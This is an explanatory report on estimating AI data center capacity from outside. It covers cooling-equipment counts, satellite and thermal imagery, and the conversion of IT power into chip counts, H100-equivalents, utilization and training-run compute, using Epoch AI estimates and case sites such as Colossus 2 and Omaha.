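An analyst who counts cooling units correctly can still misjudge power use by mistaking their type. Epoch AI used its cooling tower model to estimate that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin had a capacity of 1.5 GW, which was more than its estimate for all eight buildings at Abilene together and unrealistic for a building of Fairwater's size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which are dry and have a much lower capacity than the evaporative cooling towers it had assumed.

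The error was caught because it was so large. If the same mistake had made a 40 MW building look like a 100 MW one, the result would have seemed ordinary, and an analyst without a permit or a chip count might never have noticed. The opposite mistake, treating cooling towers as dry units, would make a large site look small.

Some buildings have no cooling equipment that an analyst can count from above. Epoch AI says that the standard Amazon Web Services data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power per rack. This is plausible, though developers could keep using such buildings for chips that run cooler.

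An inspector can rule out a large cluster at a site with too little visible cooling for one, but only if the inspector knows how the building releases its heat. Epoch AI reasons this way about one zone of Huawei's Horinger campus in China. At an AWS building, an inspector would have to rely on evidence of the electricity supply instead.

Visible cooling can also overstate how much power a site is using. Globaia lists 53 air-cooled chillers, with 20 fans each, on a roof in Melbourne where the Australian company Firmus has announced 18,400 Nvidia GPUs. Those GPUs account for 41 MW of IT power, or less than 0.8 MW per chiller. Epoch AI judged the cooling more than sufficient and recorded the announced capacity. At the New Jersey site, several extra chillers had appeared on the ground by July 2026 but did not look connected, so Epoch AI left its estimate at 50 MW. In Atlanta, xAI rents part of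 a building, and the chillers also serve the other tenants.

According to Epoch AI's methodology, newly installed cooling equipment indicates, with wide error bars, how much IT power is "really being used today". But developers install the cooling before they switch on the servers, so the units may stand idle for months.

### Signs that a site is running

Spinning fans are one sign that a cooling unit is in use. Many imaging satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so the blades of a spinning fan appear in a different place in each colour and leave coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such smears on many of the fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating.

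Vapour is another sign that a data centre is running, because the warm, moist air from a cooling tower forms a visible plume when it meets cold air. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* takes steam as clear evidence that both buildings at the Ohio site were running. At Papillion, Epoch AI found vapour in images from January 2023 and February 2024 and assumed that two buildings had started up. Both images were taken in winter, when plumes form easily. On a warm, dry day a busy tower may show no plume, so a lack of vapour is weak evidence that a building is idle.

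In an image of Alibaba's Zhangbei site in northern China from 23 December 2025, some chillers on two buildings appeared to have snow in their fan openings. Warm exhaust air would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably idle, and the ones without snow were probably running.

Evidence from cooling equipment can conflict with other sources. According to Globaia, the developer TeraWulf said in February 2026 that half of a new building at Lake Mariner in New York State was operating and that it expected the rest in March. Epoch AI lists the whole building as operational from 31 March, but a drone video from 8 May showed no cooling fans moving. The tenant may not have started using its servers, or the load may have been too small to need the fans. In July, Epoch AI still considered the building operational, based on satellite images.

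For many buildings, Epoch AI has no direct sign of when they began operating and estimates the date from the state of construction. It assumed that one Omaha building began operating six months after its roof was complete. It put another's start at the end of June 2026 because an image from mid-May showed little work left. These estimates could easily be wrong by several months, which is as long as a training run.

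Even clear images of moving fans don't show how heavily the servers are loaded. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so twice as many fans at half the speed move the same amount of air for about a quarter of the electricity. Operators therefore have good reason to run many fans slowly instead of a few quickly, and every fan could be turning whether the site is lightly or fully loaded.

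### Thermal images

Warm surfaces give off more infrared radiation than cool ones, so an infrared camera can show which cooling units are warm even when no motion or steam is visible. Its resolution determines whether it can distinguish neighboring units.

The free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites are too coarse to isolate cooling equipment. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities, gives their resolution as 100 metres per pixel, with a new image every 16 days. Each pixel covers a hectare, so a row of chillers, the roof beside it and part of a car park merge into a single temperature. Hydrosat (2026), a company that sells thermal data, advertises 30-metre pixels, which can separate large buildings but not the machines around them.

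The sharpest commercial thermal images come from the British company SatVu, whose sensor has pixels as small as 3.5 metres and works by day and night. A 5.5-metre tower fan would be less than two pixels wide, so an analyst could see whether a block of towers is warm but could not examine each fan. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* reports that its successor, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026 and became operational on 29 June. The first images SatVu released from HotSat-2 showed energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*.

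SatVu's published example of a data center is a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) says the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the site are active. The company advertised it as showing activity in near real time, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that HotSat-1 most likely took the picture in 2023, two years before its release. The article adds that Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale that uses about 700 MW, though SatVu didn't name the facility. SatVu didn't publish its own power estimate from the image, which would have been a useful test.

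SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's thermal images can show when a site starts up and whether all of it is running or only one area. Those claims are reasonable when the sky is clear and the equipment is warm. The company also promises oversight "regardless of weather", which is harder to accept because thick cloud blocks infrared radiation from the ground.

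For a closer view, SynMax flew drones with thermal cameras over the first two buildings at Abilene. It found every cooling module warm, which it calls definitive evidence that Nvidia GPUs were running AI workloads. The images are good evidence that both buildings were releasing heat, but they can't show which chips were inside, and servers running a test program before handover would warm the same equipment. SynMax and SatVu both sell this kind of monitoring, so they have an interest in presenting it favorably.

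### Why a warm image doesn't give megawatts

Most of the heat from a data center leaves in moving air or water vapour. Air is largely transparent at the wavelengths that thermal cameras use, so a camera mainly records the temperature of solid surfaces, such as fan housings and roofs. Those surfaces radiate very little of the total heat. Warming a surface by 10 °C from about 27 °C makes it emit roughly 60 watts more per square metre. With the same warming, even 5,000 square metres of cooling equipment would radiate only about 0.3 MW more, while the air blown through it could be carrying off 100 MW.

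The temperature of cooling equipment doesn't rise in step with the heat it removes. Faster fans can remove more heat while keeping the surfaces cooler, and a cooling tower can release a great deal of heat as vapour with little warming. To calculate the heat removed in megawatts, an analyst would need the flow and temperature of the air, or of the water inside the pipes. An operator can measure the water with meters on the cooling loop, but an analyst can't get those measurements from a satellite.

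IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study that combined satellite temperatures with the locations of 8,400 data centers. The researchers found that the land warmed by an average of 2 °C after a site opened, with effects up to about 10 kilometres away. David Smeulders, a professor of energy technology at Eindhoven, questioned whether the computing caused the warming, since large buildings that replace vegetation also raise land temperatures.

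A later study supports his doubt. Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation and colleagues compared 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centers near Tokyo with control sites. They calculated that warming on the scale of the earlier claims would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities could release. Harper (2026) summarises the study in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*.

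In daytime images, the ground at the Japanese sites was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it had replaced. At night, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and clusters of sites warmed the surrounding kilometres by less than 0.3 °C. In tests in drier and continental climates, night-time warming began during construction, before any servers were running.

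Hydrosat says its surface temperatures have an error of less than 2 °C. An error of even 1 °C in a single reading would be more than three times the largest night-time warming that Jing and colleagues found around the Japanese clusters.

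## From megawatts to chips and peak computing speed

To convert estimated IT power into peak computing speed, an analyst divides the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment, then multiplies the resulting number of chips by the peak speed of one chip. The answer depends heavily on the type of chip, because a megawatt of Nvidia's 2026 chips can do about five times as many 8-bit operations a second as a megawatt of H100s from 2022.

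### Dividing the power among chips

The formulas that Epoch AI uses are:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Peak speed = chips × FLOP/s per chip

Chip power is the thermal design power on the data sheet, roughly the most that a chip draws under sustained load. For an H100 it is 700 watts. Server overhead is the server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips, and it accounts for the server's ordinary processors, memory and network cards. IT overhead is total IT power divided by the power of the AI servers, and it accounts for the switches, storage and management machines outside those servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72 rack.

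An eight-GPU H100 server draws at most about 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per GPU, so its server overhead is 1.82. The IT overhead raises the total to about 1.45 kW per GPU. For a site with 100 MW of IT power:

100 MW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 69,000 chips

69,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

The GPUs themselves would use about 48 MW, less than half of the IT power.

For servers from other companies, Epoch AI replaces the two overheads with the GB200 rack's combined factor of 1.74. Applied to H100s, this factor would give 1.22 kW per chip (700 watts × 1.74), and the same 100 MW would appear to hold about 82,000 chips, 19% too many. Google's and Amazon's servers could differ from Nvidia's rack by as much, in either direction.

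The formula also assumes that every server might draw its maximum at the same moment. An operator who is confident that this won't happen can install more chips than the formula allows.

Analysts get better results when they calculate power from a known chip count, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes, but they rarely have the count. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, is an exception because its owner published figures in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that to mean server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power.

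By June 2026 the clusters in the filing added up to at least 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power after multiplying by 1.14. Epoch AI estimated about 850 MW of IT power from a count of the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from a count of the generating equipment. The highest of the three IT figures is 11% above the lowest. This agreement supports the size of the site but not the 1.14 multiplier, because a cooling estimate is far too uncertain to test a correction of 14%.

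### Traps in data sheets

Manufacturers often publish two speeds for the same chip. Nvidia lists the GB200 rack at 720 and 360 petaFLOPS for FP8 arithmetic (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP/s). The higher speed requires sparsity, which means the model contains many zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Most work doesn't use sparsity, including most frontier training as far as Epoch AI knows, so Epoch AI halves any figure that includes it. The H100's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity, which Epoch AI counts as 1.979 × 10^15.

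Forgetting to halve a figure that assumes sparsity can distort a comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares Huawei's planned Ascend 960DT, at 2 petaFLOPS in FP8, with Nvidia's H200 from 2023, at 4 petaFLOPS, and concludes that Huawei will remain well behind. But the H200 figure appears to be doubled for sparsity. Without sparsity the H200 reaches about 2 petaFLOPS, so the two chips would be about level at FP8. The same table also seems to list a doubled figure for Nvidia's B300, 10 petaFLOPS, but an undoubled 17.5 for its Rubin GPU. This makes Rubin look 1.75 times as fast as the B300 when the real ratio is 3.5.

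Halving every figure to correct for sparsity isn't a safe rule either. Nvidia includes sparsity in Rubin's inference speed but not in its training speeds, so an analyst who halved the training speeds would underestimate the site's peak training speed by half.

Chip counts can be misread in a similar way. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" joins two B200 GPUs to one CPU, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that when industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The same phrase would mean 100,000 GPUs if it referred to superchips, and 3.6 million if it referred to racks.

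The filing's 110,000 "GB200 processors" at Colossus 2 must be GPUs rather than superchips, because the site has too little power for that many superchips. They would contain 220,000 GPUs sharing 210 MW, or about 950 watts each. The GPUs alone draw around 1,000 watts each at full load, and the rest of the server needs power too.

Nvidia's newest racks also have confusing names. According to Lockwood's notes on the Rubin GPU, Nvidia first called the Rubin rack NVL144, then called it NVL72 at its January 2026 presentation. The rack has 72 GPU packages under either name. Each package is made of two pieces of silicon, so the 144 in the earlier name is the number of pieces.

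### What 100 MW buys with different chips

The next table repeats the H100 calculation for newer systems. All speeds are for 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

| System | Year | FLOP/s per MW of IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 8-GPU server | Released 2022 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 690 |
| Nvidia B200, 8-GPU server | Released 2024 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1,120 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, at 120 kW | Released 2024 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 1,330 |
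| Nvidia GB200 at Colossus 2 | Opened 2025 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 1,160 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | Released 2026 | 7.0 × 10^18 | 3,540 |
| Google TPUs, third building at Omaha | Opened 2026 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 1,400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C at Horinger | Opened 2025–2026 | 0.9 × 10^18 | 480 |

The B200 row comes from Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026), which lists a maximum of about 14.3 kW for a system with eight GPUs and 36 petaFLOPS. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* reports a load of 120 kW for the rack. The SpaceXAI filing implies about 137 kW for every 72 GPUs, close to the 140 kW Infobae assumed in estimating Astra's run. The Colossus 2 row is therefore the better guide to the rack's power needs in practice.

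Nvidia gives the Rubin figure directly, in its specification for a "100 MW AI factory" with 40,000 GPUs and a speed of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at FP8. Nvidia doesn't state whether the 100 MW is IT power or facility power. If it is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.2, each megawatt of IT power would deliver 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 7.0 × 10^18. Nvidia also bases the figure on its own site design, so a less carefully planned building might fit fewer chips.

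Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a planned site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. At Nvidia's ratio, those chips would need about 69 MW. Their 8-bit speed would match that of 243,000 H100s, which would need about 350 MW.

The Google and Huawei rows rest on weaker evidence, because they come from dividing Epoch AI's computing estimate for each site by its power estimate. Epoch AI generally calculates computing from power by assuming a chip type, so the division mostly recovers that assumption. The Huawei row has some outside support. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that the GB200 rack did 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's 910C system. The table implies a ratio of 2.4 to 2.8.

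The table omits Amazon's Trainium because its public figures for computing capacity and power come from different dates. Epoch AI put the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, and its ranking for November 2026 gives the site 1,037 MW of IT power. Amazon kept expanding the site between those dates, so dividing the two figures gives a meaningless result of 289 H100e per megawatt, well below Huawei's chips. A proper estimate would start from Trainium's chip power and 8-bit speed, then apply the combined overhead of 1.74.

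### Numerical precision

All the speeds so far are for 8-bit arithmetic. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and move less data to and from memory. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

The rule fits the H100 but not the newest chips. The table below gives peak speeds for 100 MW of IT power, in units of 10^20 FLOP/s. The GB300 succeeds the GB200 and uses 2 kW of server power per GPU, according to the SpaceXAI filing.

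| Chips in 100 MW | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69,000 H100s | 0.7 | 1.4 | No faster than FP8 |
| 44,000 GB300 GPUs | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

The GB300's FP8 and FP16 speeds are based on the assumption that Nvidia's figures include sparsity, as its GB200 figures do. Epoch AI makes the same assumption for FP8 when it converts the Colossus 2 chips.

Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at FP8 as at FP16. Chip for chip, it is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 at FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast at FP16. Most of the apparent gain between generations is therefore in low-precision arithmetic, which helps only developers who can use it.

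Training is hard to do entirely in FP8 because it consists of many small corrections to the model's parameters. In the usual FP8 format, the next number above 1 is 1.125. If a training step should raise a parameter from 1 to 1.01, an FP8 chip rounds the result back to 1 and the correction is lost. In FP16, the next number above 1 is about 1.001, so most of the correction is kept. Developers who train in FP8 usually do most of the multiplication in 8 bits but add up the results and store the parameters with more bits.

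Even a small share of 16-bit work lowers the achievable speed. If 10% of a run's operations need FP16, the combined peak of a 100 MW H100 site falls by about 9%. At a 100 MW Rubin site it falls by about 25%, from 7.0 to 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, because the FP16 operations take up a third of the time. These losses are in addition to the usual gap between peak speed and the speed of a real workload.

Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use FP8 without sparsity, and that inference is more likely to use a 4-bit integer format. It qualifies the training claim with "to the best of our knowledge", and developers rarely publish the details. Training may be moving towards 4 bits. Epoch AI describes the common formats for AI as 8 or 4 bits, and Nvidia now publishes a 4-bit training speed for Rubin, which suggests that it expects customers to train that way. If a developer trained in 4 bits,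 100 MW of Rubin GPUs would have twice the peak speed calculated with Epoch AI's method, and the difference would not be visible from outside the building.

Numerical precision also matters when comparing training runs or writing rules about them. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP that doesn't name a format, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although an H100 takes twice as long to do the 16-bit operation and a Rubin GPU takes more than four times as long.

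Estimates can agree by accident. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, a figure for FP16 that counts only the chip's own 700 watts. Multiplying it by 100 MW gives 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the same as the 8-bit calculation for a whole cluster. The two match because using FP16 instead of 8-bit halves the result, and leaving out the cluster's power overheads almost exactly doubles it. These errors wouldn't cancel for a Rubin site.

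### Working out which chips are inside

Analysts can't see the chips from above, and an operator may not say what it installed. In that case, Epoch AI infers the chip type from the site's owner and the date it began operating. It estimates how many chips of each type each company owns over time and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. By this method, a Google site that opened in early 2026 would hold a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7, and a Microsoft site operating by mid-2025 would hold Nvidia B200s.

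The ownership estimates rest on financial reports and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the example of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Its TPU shipments rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing speed doubled to 2 million H100e. The average chip was therefore equal to 2.5 H100s, about the same as a B200, and about a fifth faster than the average chip in the previous quarter. Google buildings that open a few months later should hold faster chips on average, even if they use the same power.

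But sales figures cover a company's whole fleet, and a company can send its newest chips to one building and older ones to another. A building's age is also a weak guide to the chips inside. Epoch AI found that developers were still training frontier models on leading chips a median of 3.9 years after the chips' release, so a developer could reasonably be training on H100s in 2026. An operator can also replace the servers in an old building without changing its exterior.

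Some of the ownership data come from data centers. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from xAI's sites, and Amazon's chips partly from Amazon's sites. It says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data, which leaves it with less evidence for these two companies.

A future building at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia will reportedly have room for 100,000 Ascend 950-series accelerators. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes they will be the 950DT version, based on the expected opening date, and reduces the number of chips to 76% of capacity, the reported share of racks in use across the area.

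A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than the error in the power estimate. Suppose a site's IT power is estimated at 100 MW, and the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way. If the chips could be either H100s or GB200s, the peak speed could be from 49,000 to 163,000 H100e. If Rubin GPUs were also possible, the upper end would rise to about 500,000. A permit or a photograph of a server room that ruled out one chip generation would narrow the range more than a more accurate count of cooling units.

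### Omaha and Colossus 2

The buildings on Google's Omaha campus are nearly identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of chip generation. Epoch AI puts each building's IT power at 79 MW.

| Omaha building | Starts operating | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
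| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing speed of the first for the same power. The last two rows depend on chips that Google has not yet installed, and Epoch AI expects those buildings only because Google has cleared land for them. The first three rows are also estimates, based on the same reasoning about owners and dates.

The three operating buildings at Omaha together have about 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1.11 million on 946 MW, or 1,175 per megawatt. Its ratio is higher because, by Epoch AI's estimate, it contains only B200s and B300s. Applying Omaha's ratio to Colossus 2's power would give about 795,000 H100e, 29% less than Epoch AI's estimate.

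The ratio at Colossus 2 depends partly on how Epoch AI read the filing. SpaceXAI described its latest expansion as at least 220,000 GB300 processors and "over 400 additional megawatts", and Epoch AI used 400 MW. If the expansion drew 2 kW per GPU, as the previous cluster did, it would need 440 MW, and the site would have about 990 MW of IT power.

### How quickly efficiency improves

According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, "doubling in efficiency approximately every 2.7 years". These rates don't match, since a gain of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about two years, and doubling in 2.7 years requires only 29% a year. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives 40% a year and a doubling time of two years, which agree. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 2.7 years for GPUs in general and 3.0 years for GPUs used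 in machine learning, so the overview may have combined results from different analyses.

Other comparisons also give gains in computing per watt of 40% a year or less. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing grew about fourfold each year when better hardware is included, which implies a 33% gain per watt. A range of 30 to 40% a year seems fair, and the 60% that Scher and Thiergart cite looks high. Over three years, computing per watt would rise 2.2-fold at 30%, 2.7-fold at 40% and 4.1-fold at 60%.

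The rate of improvement also depends on the number format. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed per megawatt rose about fivefold, or 51% a year, while 16-bit speed per megawatt rose about 2.4-fold, or 24% a year. Part of the fast trend therefore came from chips getting better at computing with shorter numbers. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from shortening them are over, with little or no room to go below 4 bits.

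As chips become more efficient, any limit set in megawatts becomes weaker each year. About 19 MW of Rubin GPUs match the 8-bit speed of 100 MW of H100s. For a developer who needs 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the figure is about 43 MW.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100e counts only peak 8-bit speed, not memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI calls its conversions approximate and considers them most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, also warns that operations per second are only part of what matters.

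Peak computing speed does not account for memory bandwidth, which can differ widely between chips with the same peak speed. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT at 1 petaFLOPS each for FP8, so each counts as half an H100e. But the 950DT's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second and the 950PR's only 1.6, so the 950DT would be much faster at any task limited by memory bandwidth.

Inference often depends on memory and communication between chips as well as peak computing speed, and Epoch AI's separate Inference Performance Index includes both. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia claims that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens (fragments of text) per megawatt as the GB200 on one particular model, although its 8-bit speed per megawatt is only about three times as high.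 Nvidia has an interest in the larger figure, but Epoch AI's index also suggests that inference performance is growing faster than 8-bit speed. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the performance of Google's new TPU 8i "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. An analyst can't convert such a claim into H100e without a speed in FLOP/s.

The unit also treats 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point (FP8) numbers as equal, although training mostly needs the latter. This may explain why Epoch AI projects only 270 H100e per megawatt for the Horinger building with Ascend 950DT chips (about 37,000 H100e on 135 MW), compared with 480 for the buildings with older chips. Huawei is unlikely to have made its newer chip so much less efficient. More probably, Epoch AI counts the older chips by their integer speed, because they have no fast FP8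 mode, and the newer ones by their FP8 speed. The H100e figures would then greatly overstate the older buildings' training speed per megawatt.

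## From peak computing speed to the size of a training run

A site's peak speed assumes that every chip does arithmetic without pause. To estimate the size of a training run, an analyst scales that figure down and multiplies it by time:

Training compute = peak speed × utilization × share of the site × duration

Utilization is the chips' average speed over the run as a fraction of their peak speed. The share is the fraction of the site's chips used for the run, and the duration is in seconds. Developers seldom publish any of these values, and satellite images don't show them.

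### Why chips run far below their peak

The usual measure for language models is model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as the tokens processed per second, times the FLOP the model needs per token, divided by the chips' peak FLOP/s. MFU includes only arithmetic that the model requires, so it excludes calculations that a chip repeats because it had no memory to store the first result.

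Much of the gap between peak and actual speed comes from chips waiting for data. A chip can multiply numbers faster than its memory delivers them, and because the chips depend on each other's results, they all wait for the slowest one. Ordinary monitoring software may still show a waiting chip as busy. Power draw is no better a guide to actual speed, since Epoch AI puts the average draw during training at about three quarters of the maximum, while large runs often reach only about a fifth of peak speed.

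Minor software faults can waste a lot of computing capacity. Reflection AI trained its language model Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). One routine used so much of each GPU that it delayed the exchange of data between GPUs, and replacing it shortened every training step by 10%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse case at Nvidia, where a team training a robot model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on. Turning it off raised the GPUs' utilization 2.5-fold.

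Hardware failures add to the loss. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). A single failure can stop the whole job, which has to restart from its last saved state.

Beam's run restarted 103 times. Training took a median of about ten minutes to resume, and the chips then needed another half hour to return to 90% of their normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching that speed. Reflection AI also lost 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes. Overall, 77% of the 21.9 days went to steps that contributed to the finished model. That share rose to 92% in the last fifth of the run, after engineers had fixed some of the causes of lost time.

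### Measured rates

While Beam was training steadily, its chips reached 21% of their 16-bit peak. Slow recoveries after restarts brought the average down to 18%. Multiplying by 77%, the share of time that was productive, gives about 14% for the whole run, which is the figure to use in the formula.

Nvidia's own figures are similar. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs across a group of the company's clusters averaged about 20% of peak speed over two weeks, below the 35 to 50% they call healthy. A separate set of 608 jobs averaged 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56% for its own training. It cites an engineering handbook in which H100s doing only matrix multiplication, the core of AI arithmetic, reach about 80%, so its training ran at about 70% of the speed achievable in practice.

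| Workload | When | Chips | Utilization of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady running | 2026 report | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Beam, including interruptions | 2026 report | 6,144 GB300s | 14% |
| Beam, later training on very long texts | 2026 report | Not stated | 7.7% |
| Nvidia research jobs, average of 608 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% |
| The nine largest of those jobs | Aug–Sep 2025 | 5,888 H100s | 14% |
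| *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 report | H100s | 56% |

The type of model probably explains part of the spread. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters. The chips therefore do less arithmetic for each piece of data they move.

Developers can also get their own rate wrong. One Nvidia job on 288 GPUs appeared to run at 54% of peak speed, among the best in the fleet, until Pedersen and colleagues checked the counters on the chips and got 26%. The training software had overstated the model's arithmetic about threefold, and correcting that error lowered the 54% to 18%.

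*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, runs at 15 to 35% of peak speed. Denain and Wu chose this range for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links, so it may be slightly low for other chips. Beam falls just below the range and *Deep Ignorance* well above it.

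Utilization is much harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the chips in this stage run inference to generate attempts. Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

Reinforcement learning is now large enough that estimates of training compute need to include it. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more than twice the chip time of its pretraining. It would have added 6 × 10^23 FLOP to the pretraining total of about 3.3 × 10^24 at 1% utilization, and 1.1 × 10^25 at 20%. So an outsider's estimate of the total could range from about 4 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the developer published its chip counts and dates.

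### Matching the rate to the right peak

All the percentages above are fractions of a 16-bit peak, but H100e is based on 8-bit speed. Multiplying an 8-bit peak by one of these percentages doubles the estimate for an H100 site and more than quadruples it for a site with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic may not give a developer most of the extra peak speed. Nvidia normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in a 6,144-GPU run that lasted about 30 days. When engineers switched the run to 16-bit only during debugging, the chips did about as many operations per second as before, and utilization rose only because it was measured against a lower peak. In that run, at least, something other than arithmetic speed limited the chips, so the higher low-precision peak was of little use.

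It is also unclear how much training uses 8 bits. Epoch AI thinks most frontier runs do, but Beam trained mainly in 16 bits, and Denain and Wu treated only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, as trained in 8 bits.

### A 100 MW site for 90 days

A site with 100 MW of IT power can hold about 69,000 H100s, with a combined 16-bit peak of 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Suppose they all train one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and reach 23% of that peak, the geometric midpoint of Denain and Wu's range.

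6.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 0.23 × 1 × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The same assumptions give about 2.0 × 10^26 for GB300s and 2.9 × 10^26 for Rubin GPUs. Mistakenly using Rubin's 8-bit peak would give 1.3 × 10^27, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4, which was trained at a site three times the size.

### How much of a site works on one run

The weakest assumption in the example is that the whole site is used for one model. Even a dedicated cluster doesn't use every GPU that way. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest as spares, which ran less important jobs. The 6,144 GPUs it used would therefore have occupied 96 racks containing 6,912 GPUs.

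The chips at larger sites serve several purposes at once, and sometimes several companies. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 filing in which SpaceX reported that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so the division of capacity could change during a training run.

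A large site can also train many models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many GPT-4-scale runs the biggest site could complete each month, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Company accounts give some idea of the usual split. The best breakdown is Epoch AI's, which covers OpenAI in 2024 and is based mainly on press reports of documents shown to investors.

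| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

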